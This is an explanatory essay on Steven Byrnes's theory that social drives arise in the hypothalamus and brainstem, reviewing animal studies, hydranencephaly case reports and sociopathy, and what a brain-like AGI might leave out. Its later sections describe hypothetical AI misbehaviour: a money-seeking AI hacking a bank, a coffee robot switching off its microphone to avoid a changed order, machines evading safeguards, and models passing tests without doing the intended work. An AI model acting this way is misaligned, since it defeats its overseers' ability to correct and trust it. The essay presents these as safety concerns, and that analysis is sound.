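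The vole findings are evidence against treating oxytocin as the social drive itself, but the hypothalamus has other social circuits. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard identified two groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus. One is active while a mouse is alone and makes it seek company. The other becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions, and reduces the need for more contact. Seeing and smelling other mice doesn't satisfy this need without touch. The brain controls hunger and thirst in a similar way.

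This supports Byrnes's theory more directly than any of the patients do, because it identifies cells in the hypothalamus that regulate the wish for company. Nobody has shown that people have equivalent cells or studied a person who has lost only those cells. The wish for company is also only part of social motivation, since a lonely mouse can want another mouse beside it without caring how that mouse is doing.

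### Rats without a cortex

In the opposite experiment, surgeons have removed the cortex from many rats, either at birth or in adulthood, to see which drives remain. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reports that someone glancing at such a rat in an ordinary cage would not notice anything wrong, although an expert could tell from its posture and movement.

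Rats without a cortex groom, swim, defend themselves and play with other rats. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, though they leave out some of the usual movements and perform others abnormally. Females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups to maturity, despite some deficiencies as mothers. Rats without a cortex also do as well as normal rats on several learning tests. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy behave similarly, and can learn to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze by sight.

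Merker gives a second reason to think these behaviours originate below the cortex. Electrically stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus of an intact animal often makes it perform a complete, natural-looking action, such as exploring, eating or attacking. Stimulating higher or lower parts of the nervous system more often produces fragments of behaviour.

Merker explains this with a circuit in and around the roof of the midbrain. An animal must decide where to direct itself, what to do and which need to satisfy. The superior colliculus maps the places around the animal. It also receives signals about possible actions from the basal ganglia, and about needs from the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the middle of the midbrain. He argues that combining this information produces a basic form of consciousness, to which the cortex adds much richer content.

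The rats are good evidence that play, mating and maternal behaviour do not require a cortex. They don't show that the hypothalamus and brainstem are enough, because the animals still have their basal ganglia, and Merker acknowledges that some of the behaviour depends on these. A rat's social life also depends less on the cortex than a person's does.

### Children without cerebral hemispheres

Hydranencephaly is the nearest human equivalent. A stroke or another injury before birth destroys most of both cerebral hemispheres, and fluid takes their place. StatPearls, a medical reference work, lists blockage of both internal carotid arteries as a common cause and notes the basal ganglia and brainstem remain. Unlike hydrocephalus, which mostly compresses the cortex, hydranencephaly destroys it. Some cortex usually survives, often at the back of the brain or along the midline, but it may be scarred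 or disconnected.

A baby with the condition can seem normal for months. Severe disabilities then become obvious, including stiff or weak muscles and often seizures. Doctors have commonly considered these children vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues disagreed in 1999, after examining four of the children at home and judging all four to be conscious.

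Merker joined an internet group for the children's families in 2003, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and later spent a week with five families. The children, aged ten months to five years, smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when upset. A familiar adult could build up a game until a child went from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked hanging objects to make a noise or used switches to turn on favourite toys.

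### What the caregivers report

Merker and Barb Aleman, who founded the families' group, then analysed a survey of 108 caregivers. The table shows some of the answers reported in *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014). About 90 caregivers answered most of the questions.

| Question about the child | Yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Knows immediate family members | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
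| One person can comfort the child more than another | 89% |
| Can call attention to himself or herself | 67% |
| Understands what people say | 38% |
| Activates switches purposefully | 31% |
| Can make choices | 27% |
| Gives hugs or kisses | 26% |
| Takes turns in play | 16% |
| Uses any words meaningfully | 14% |

The written answers most relevant to social motivation describe when a child was most likely to call for attention. Caregivers gave 55 such descriptions, and 37 mentioned company, sometimes along with bodily needs such as hunger. One boy, left in the living room while his family was in the kitchen, would "squeal till we come and talk to him". If the description is accurate, he was making an effort to get company, which is a better sign of wanting it than a smile when someone arrives.

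Parents who love a severely disabled child may mistake a reflex for recognition. Aleman and Merker reply that the caregivers often answered no when they would have liked to answer yes. For example, 91% had never seen the child touch or rub a part of the body that hurt. The caregivers also correctly reported that the children's hearing was much better than their sight, although few would have known the anatomical reason.

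These answers make widespread exaggeration unlikely, but caregivers could still be wrong about recognition, which is harder to judge than whether a child has ever rubbed a sore arm. A child may respond to how a parent holds them, or to the routine of being fed, without knowing who the person is. Twenty-nine of the children in the survey had died, so some answers relied on memory. The caregivers also came from a support group and its website, where families whose children respond more may be more likely to take part.

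Aleman and Merker also somewhat overstate what the typical child can do. They meant to include only traits on which at least 75% of the caregivers agreed, but they include responding to one's own name, which only 66% reported. They also include reactions to conspicuous objects, although 76% answered no to the relevant question.

*Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* describes objective vision tests in one child, who responded to a moving face near the centre of the visual field but not elsewhere, and did not respond to a moving spot of light. The child also responded to a striped drum, so may have needed a large moving pattern rather than a face in particular.

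### The nearly unresponsive cases

Other doctors have described people with hydranencephaly who responded much less. Gwern recounts two cases published in 2000 by Gary McAbee and colleagues. One patient needed a feeding tube and turned his head towards sounds, music and needle pricks. The other had "no definite awareness of his environment" and did not look at objects or follow them with his eyes. Gwern concludes that people with the condition are little better off than people in a coma. Bae (2008) reported the case of a woman in an institution who, Aleman and Merker acknowledge, seemed to be in a vegetative state.

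The setting may explain part of the disagreement. When caregivers described how the children distinguished family from strangers, 60% of the answers mentioned avoidance, distress or becoming still around strangers. A doctor who meets such a child in a clinic could therefore see them at their least responsive. Children in institutions may also get too little attention to develop social responses. The injuries also vary, and Shewmon's four children may have had less damage than McAbee's two patients.

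Survival estimates differ for a similar reason. Gwern gives 19 years as the record, but the oldest person known to Aleman and Merker was 35. Their survival curve for 357 people shows roughly the same small share dying at each age. The curve probably overstates survival, since parents whose baby dies within days have less reason to join a support group.

### Whether the remaining cortex explains the behaviour

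Merker argues that the remaining cortex can't account for what children with hydranencephaly do. Part of the visual cortex often survives, but the auditory cortex hardly ever does. If the remaining cortex were responsible, the children should see better than they hear, but the opposite is true. The brainstem's hearing centres are intact, whereas the loss of blood supply often damages the optic nerves.

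This argument is strong for hearing but weaker for social feelings, because the tissue that sometimes survives includes the underside of the temporal lobes and the inner part of the frontal lobes, which could contribute to a preference for familiar people. This makes the case of a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed in the 1920s especially important. She could smile, although an examination after her death found no brain tissue above the thalamus and a thalamus that did not work. Her case shows only that the brainstem can produce a smile, since smiling doesn't establish that she preferred one person to another.

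Recognising a particular voice must involve learning, since no gene could specify what a child's mother sounds like. Byrnes holds that the hypothalamus and brainstem do little learning of this kind. If he is right, the children must use other tissue, such as their basal ganglia, cerebellum or remaining cortex, to learn to recognise people. Their social behaviour may therefore depend on a small part of the Learning Subsystem as well as on innate social drives.

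### Behaviour and consciousness

Byrnes does not accept Merker's argument that the children are conscious. In a comment on the post *Correcting a misconception*, he agrees that they behave in ways people intuitively associate with consciousness, but says that language models and artificial agents trained by reward do too. He therefore counts the behaviour as evidence, but not strong evidence.

The psychologist Anton Coenen raised a related objection in his reply to Merker, *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this* (2007). He agrees that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but distinguishes this from having experiences. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex*, on Philosophy of Brains, proposes looking for something like the difference between dreaming and dreamless sleep in these children, since they can't say what they feel.

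Aleman and Merker cite the children's absence seizures, during which a child stares blankly for seconds or minutes. Most caregivers of children who had these seizures said they could easily tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that the child can only be returning to consciousness. This doesn't answer Byrnes, because the caregivers can observe only that the child stops responding and then starts again.

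The objection matters less for social motivation, because a boy who squeals until his family comes has some kind of drive for company, whether or not Merker is right about what he experiences. But it is still a reason not to read too much into a smile, since laughter and crying are partly innate responses that a child could produce without wanting anything.

### Half of a double dissociation

Children with hydranencephaly provide fairly good evidence that people can have social drives without general intelligence, which is one half of a double dissociation. Most cannot understand speech or make choices, yet many seem to seek company and find comfort in particular people.

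These children alone, though, may show only that it is easier to calm down at a familiar voice than to solve a new problem. A double dissociation also requires people who lose social drives but keep general intelligence. People with craniopharyngioma come closest, since some have normal IQs and withdraw from others. But their hypothalamus is only partly damaged, many also have frontal damage, and the tests measured their social ability rather than their social drives. People with vasopressin deficiency respond less to MDMA but have not clearly lost any social drive. The double dissociation is therefore incomplete in people, though the mouse experiments make the missing half more plausible by showing that specific cells in the hypothalamus regulate the need for company.

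The evidence is even weaker for wanting things to go well for others. A rat without a cortex can feed and protect her pups, so some caring behaviour survives. The families' reports are mostly about children who want comfort, play or company for themselves. But a child who can barely move and doesn't understand speech would have few ways to show concern for someone else, so its absence from the reports is not good evidence that such concern begins in the cortex.

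## What a brain-like AGI could leave out

Neurologists haven't found anyone who clearly lost the social drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem but kept general intelligence. Byrnes thinks engineers may build a brain-like AGI without those drives. A brain-like AGI is an artificial general intelligence that uses the same learning and motivation algorithms as the brain. Its designers would need some version of the Learning Subsystem, but they could write their own Steering Subsystem, and Byrnes thinks they could leave out most of what evolution put in ours.

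### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories.

| Category | Examples | In people? | In a future AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: required for general intelligence | Curiosity; attention to people and language; signals that help set up the learning system | Yes | Yes |
| B: everything else in the human set | Sympathy, guilt, loyalty, hunger, pain, awe | Yes, in varying strength | Only if designers learn how these drives work and choose to include them |
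| C: newly invented | Raising a company's bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Whatever designers choose |

Curiosity is Byrnes's main example of Category A. A machine that knows nothing has no reason to explore unless exploring is rewarding in itself. He thinks designers could switch this drive off later, because a machine that is trying to invent a solar cell will have learned that looking for information helps.

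A machine driven only by curiosity might learn nothing useful, since it could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborn babies seem to have brainstem circuits that draw their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects an AGI to need something similar. He thinks this would be easy to build, because a program that roughly distinguishes speech from other sounds would be enough.

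Category A is partly guesswork, and Byrnes put question marks beside several of its items. Its border with Category B is also less clear than in the table. If a learner must be drawn to faces and voices, it needs at least one social drive, although being interested in people is different from wishing them well.

Byrnes sees the most danger in Category C. A programmer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it for increasing a bank balance, which would work until the AI became capable enough to hack into the bank. Even a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants belongs in this category, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one.

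He concludes that a brain-like AGI would by default have motives very unlike ours. Its designers would have to include Category A, would add drives from Category C to make the machine do its job, and would leave out sympathy because they don't know how to program it. Evidence from brain injuries can help us test whether intelligence requires sympathy, but not predict what designers will do.

### People with unusual social drives

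Byrnes's main evidence that Category B is optional comes from high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple well and says they understood science and other people and carried out elaborate plans. He also mentions an instructor in Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* who taught empathy to psychopaths and found that they only got better at faking it.

Psychopaths have weak concern for others, but they aren't missing a brain structure. Byrnes agrees that their social circuits are probably built like everyone else's but with different settings. Some settings may be so low that a drive is effectively absent. The sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than toys, so they had some social drives. In *The Intense World Theory of Autism*, he speculates that the circuits involved in empathy react too weakly in psychopathy and too strongly in autism. For example, a conversation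 with eye contact might bore a psychopath and overwhelm an autistic person.

In 2007, Henry Markram, Tania Rinaldi and Kamila Markram proposed the theory of autism in the title. They studied rats exposed before birth to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that also makes autism more likely in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. Neurons in the rats' local circuits had 50% more direct connections than usual and reacted more strongly. Remington and Frith (2014) welcomed the theory's biological basis and its more positive view of autism, but experiments on rats can't show why a person avoids eye contact.

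A brain-scanning study gives some support. When autistic people looked at faces, the cortical area that specialises in faces was less active than in other people. But they also spent less time looking at the eyes, and the more they looked at them, the more active the area was. Their amygdalae responded more strongly than other people's.

If the theory is right, many autistic people avoid company because it is too intense, not because they don't want it. Scientific American's *Autism* mentions autobiographies that describe loneliness and a strong wish for friends. Autism is therefore poor evidence that intelligence can exist without social drives. Byrnes also lists people with schizophrenia, but only to say that their social drives differ from other people's. S.M. doesn't support his argument either, because Byrnes places the amygdala, which she lost, in the Learning Subsystem.

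The remaining example, sociopaths, supports the narrower claim that people can be highly intelligent with very little concern for others. This is nearly enough to support Byrnes's warning, since a powerful machine with as little concern for others as a sociopath would be dangerous.

Sociopaths are also better evidence than adults with brain injuries in one respect, because their concern for others was weak from childhood. An adult who loses a brain structure may keep what they learned while it worked, as EVR kept his knowledge of social rules. Sociopaths never had a period of normal concern to learn from, so if they still became intelligent, strong concern for others wasn't necessary for learning to think.

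In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If so, an adult who lost an innate social drive would remember what kindness is but gradually stop wanting to be kind. An adult could go on caring after losing the amygdala, because the drive would survive and continue to reward kindness.

### How a built-in drive could apply to a friend

The hypothalamus has no concept of a particular friend, so Byrnes has to explain how it could reward someone for that friend's happiness. His answer relies on the Thought Assessors, the learned predictors that link the contents of the cortex to hard-wired signals. He set it out in a 2024 post, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and released a preprint version in May 2026.

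Suppose Maya sees her friend Tom burn his hand. Circuits in her brainstem detect a face or a human voice and switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that roughly means she is thinking about another person. Byrnes guesses that this signal is in the hypothalamus.

A predictor learns to anticipate this signal from the activity of Maya's cortex. Eventually, just thinking of Tom can switch it on.

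The brainstem also directs attention, which affects what the predictors learn. If Maya is daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs past, her predictors could wrongly link the singer with fright. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces her attention onto the spider before the predictors learn.

He uses the same mechanism to explain how Maya detects Tom's pain. Her cortex contains models of bodily feelings, which normally follow the signals from her own body. When she notices Tom, her attention to those signals drops for a fraction of a second. The models then represent whatever feeling fits her thoughts, and because she is thinking about Tom, that feeling is pain.

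A predictor that has learned from Maya's own pain now responds to this pattern. The signal for thinking about another person is on, so the hypothalamus treats the pain as Tom's. The predictor has to stop learning at this moment, or it would learn that Tom's burns don't hurt Maya and stop responding to them.

The hypothalamus then turns Tom's apparent feeling into a reward or punishment for Maya. Byrnes draws this as a circuit and doesn't give an equation, but a simple version would be

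reward = friendliness × importance × other person's pleasure

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Importance depends on how strongly Maya's body is aroused when she notices the person. If friendliness is 1, importance is 0.5 and Tom's pleasure is −2, Maya's reward is −1, and she wants his pain to stop. If Tom were an enemy, with friendliness −1, the same burn would give her a reward of +1. Byrnes therefore thinks one circuit produces both compassion and spite.

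The circuit would respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact with Maya, which is also when that person is likely to be thinking about her. So she would often be rewarded when people are pleased with her in particular, and would come to want their approval. Byrnes thinks this explains much of people's concern with status and social rules.

Sympathy of this kind would be risky to copy into a machine on its own. Maya can end her discomfort by helping Tom, but she can also look away, decide that he deserved it or convince herself that he is fine. Sympathy could even lead her to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually keeps people from doing such things.

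Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the brief simulation of other people's feelings, and much less sure about the circuit for compassion and spite. Nobody has found that circuit in a brain. There is better evidence that animals can generate rewards from things they have learned. According to Asterisk, some dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song.

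### Why damage to the cortex could reduce caring

Byrnes guesses that the predictor that detects other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. Someone who lost it could still want money or food for themselves, but another person's pleasure would have less effect on their rewards. This fits Lockwood's finding that vmPFC damage reduced the effort people made for a stranger but not the effort they made for themselves.

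The theory could also explain why damage in infancy is often worse, because a baby who loses the predictor has to learn social rules without it. The person who had early prefrontal damage but no significant problems may have developed a similar predictor elsewhere in the brain.

These explanations are plausible, but researchers had reported the effects of vmPFC damage long before Byrnes guessed where the predictor was. The theory needs to predict something that nobody has tested yet.

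Roger's case offers such a test. He has almost no anterior cingulate and very little healthy medial prefrontal cortex. Byrnes thinks loneliness, play and love depend on other circuits, so Roger's enjoyment of company is consistent with the theory. But if the predictor is where Byrnes guesses, Roger should make unusually little effort to help someone in pain.

Results from people with amygdala damage are mixed. Byrnes suspects that the amygdala contains a second predictor, which learns how much a particular person should arouse us. Without this predictor, people should treat friends and strangers more alike. The South African women with basolateral damage treated them more alike in the squeezing task, but not when dividing money.

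Even if Byrnes is right that social drives originate in the hypothalamus and brainstem, copying those drives alone wouldn't make a machine caring. The machine would also need to recognise people's feelings and connect them to its rewards. In people, that connection seems to depend partly on the cortex.

### Part by part

The table applies the evidence from patients to a machine. "Leave out" means the machine could probably do without anything like the structure, and "replace" means it would need another way to do the same job.

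| Part | For capability | For caring about others |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Needed, or an equivalent learning system | Needed to represent other people |
| Second hemisphere | Leave out | Probably leave out |
| Cerebellum | Leave out if the hardware is fast | Probably leave out |
| Hippocampus | Replace with another fast memory | Probably leave out, though memory helps friendships |
| Amygdala | Leave out | Unclear; adults can care without it, but children may need it to learn to |
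| vmPFC | Replace for real-life decisions | Replace; something must connect others' feelings to choices |
| Insula and anterior cingulate | Probably leave out | Unclear; Roger wants company, but nobody has tested whether he helps |
| Basal ganglia | Replace; something must start actions and learn from reward | Replace |
| Thalamus | Replace with other data links | Replace |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem: control of the body and wakefulness | Replace with ordinary engineering | Leave out |
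| Hypothalamus and brainstem: curiosity and attention to people | Probably needed early in learning | Probably needed early in learning |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem: other social drives | Probably leave out | Needed, or a designed substitute |

If Byrnes is right, a machine with fast wiring doesn't need a cerebellum, but leaving it out would save less computing power than one might expect from its number of neurons. Estimates of the brain's computing power often count the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons, and the cerebellum has a smaller share of those signals than of the brain's neurons. If its share of the signals is under half, leaving it out would lower such an estimate by less than a factor of two.

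Byrnes bases his own estimate on a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals per second on average, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Byrnes prefers the lower part of that range, up to 10¹⁴, and allows one arithmetic operation per signal:

10¹⁴ signals per second × 1 operation per signal = 10¹⁴ operations per second

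He considers this a generous upper limit, because engineers could run the brain's learning algorithm directly without simulating every neuron. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers with far less computation than a laptop needs to simulate the calculator's transistors. He would therefore lower the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify the number.

An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one computer with this card could run an AGI at human speed with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was then 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than 3,000 times the card's speed, for a less demanding definition of AGI. Compared with a disagreement this large, leaving out the cerebellum would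 make little difference to the estimated computing requirement.

Byrnes was less sure about memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, but raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He didn't change his estimate of computing power, which covers running an AGI but not training one.

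### A cortex without goals

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and now studies the cortex, also divides the brain into a learning part and an older part that supplies drives, but he draws a much more reassuring conclusion. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory* (2025), he compares the cortex to a map, which has no purposes of its own but can be used for good or bad ones. His team is building software that works like the cortex, and they don't intend to copy the parts of the brain that produce aggression. He thinks the danger is in how people use such software.

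Byrnes agrees that the cortex has no goals of its own but replies that nobody plans to use a cortex alone. Hawkins, for example, looks forward to robots that build things on Mars. Someone would have to program the part that rates these robots' plans as good or bad, which is hard to do without accidentally creating dangerous goals. In an example Byrnes takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If its owner is about to ask for tea instead, the robot has a reason to switch off its microphone, because hearing the order would stop it from fetching the coffee.

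Hawkins expects engineers to add safeguards, as carmakers add automatic brakes. Byrnes thinks this is worth doing but unlikely to be enough, because an intelligent machine, unlike a car, might look for ways around its safeguards.

He also doubts that a system could become very capable without rewards. Solving a hard problem involves choosing which ideas to pursue and when to drop them, and he thinks people learn to do this because some thoughts are more rewarding than others. People with auto-activation deficit offer some support for this view. The professor failed the card-sorting test, which requires learning from feedback. However, Laplane's bridge player could still think well when prompted, just as Hawkins's map is useful to someone who has a destination.

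Hawkins is probably right that a model of the world is fairly safe by itself. But this isn't a good reason to expect complete machines to be safe, because he leaves the risky part to whoever uses his technology. He does say they will have to be careful with it.

### Other views of the division

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, thinks AI researchers have largely worked out how to design networks and learning rules but know much less about which training signals to use. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to learn how brains produce friendliness. He cautions that even if we understood these circuits perfectly, we might not know how to steer a superintelligent machine.

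Evolutionary psychologists who believe in inborn modules reject Byrnes's division. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he also mentions researchers who reject it and say that evolution "pretrained" the cortex, so that it starts life with useful abilities. If either group is right, designers might have to copy some of the cortex's initial wiring, as well as its learning algorithm, to get general intelligence. That wiring could include social motives, which would make it harder to keep the intelligence without the kindness.

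Drawing on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's work on cultural learning, one of Byrnes's readers suggested instead that children may absorb kindness from the people around them without being rewarded for it, much as they absorb the grammar of their language. If so, a machine could also learn kindness from a kind culture. Byrnes replied that children everywhere discover they could be mean or dishonest, so they still need a reason to choose kindness. He thinks the wish to imitate people we admire is itself a social drive. This seems right, but children could still learn much of what counts as kind from their culture.

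### What the AI models of 2026 add

The leading AI models of 2026 do mathematics and write software at an expert level without a hypothalamus and without hunger or any other drive that evolution gave people. They are more direct evidence than any patient that expert reasoning doesn't require Category B, because even a sociopath has most human drives.

However, the models learned from text written by people who had these drives. Those people's curiosity determined what they found out and wrote down, so the text is full of human concerns. It may therefore have substituted for Category A by directing the models' learning towards people, language and technology. Their success doesn't show that a machine starting from raw sights and sounds could learn as much without drives of its own.

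Language models learned from many descriptions of kindness and from moral arguments, so a considerate answer, which a sociopath can also give, is weak evidence that a model has anything like sympathy. But the models raise a problem for one of Byrnes's arguments. He points out that if MuZero, a game-playing program, received a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. A language model can learn to produce moral arguments by predicting text, without a reward for being moral.

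Byrnes answers that language models and brain-like AGI are very different. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, which may make them easier to align but limits their ability to work out things that no person has already worked out. In January 2026 he wrote that they were far from being able to found a company and run it for years without human help. Models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which narrows the gap, but running a company for years is a much longer task.

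Marblestone thinks Byrnes's theory will have little relevance to AI safety if language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design. But developers also train these models with rewards, such as a reward for code that passes a test. That reward belongs in Category C and creates the problem Byrnes describes with the bank balance, because a model can sometimes pass the test without doing what the programmer wanted.
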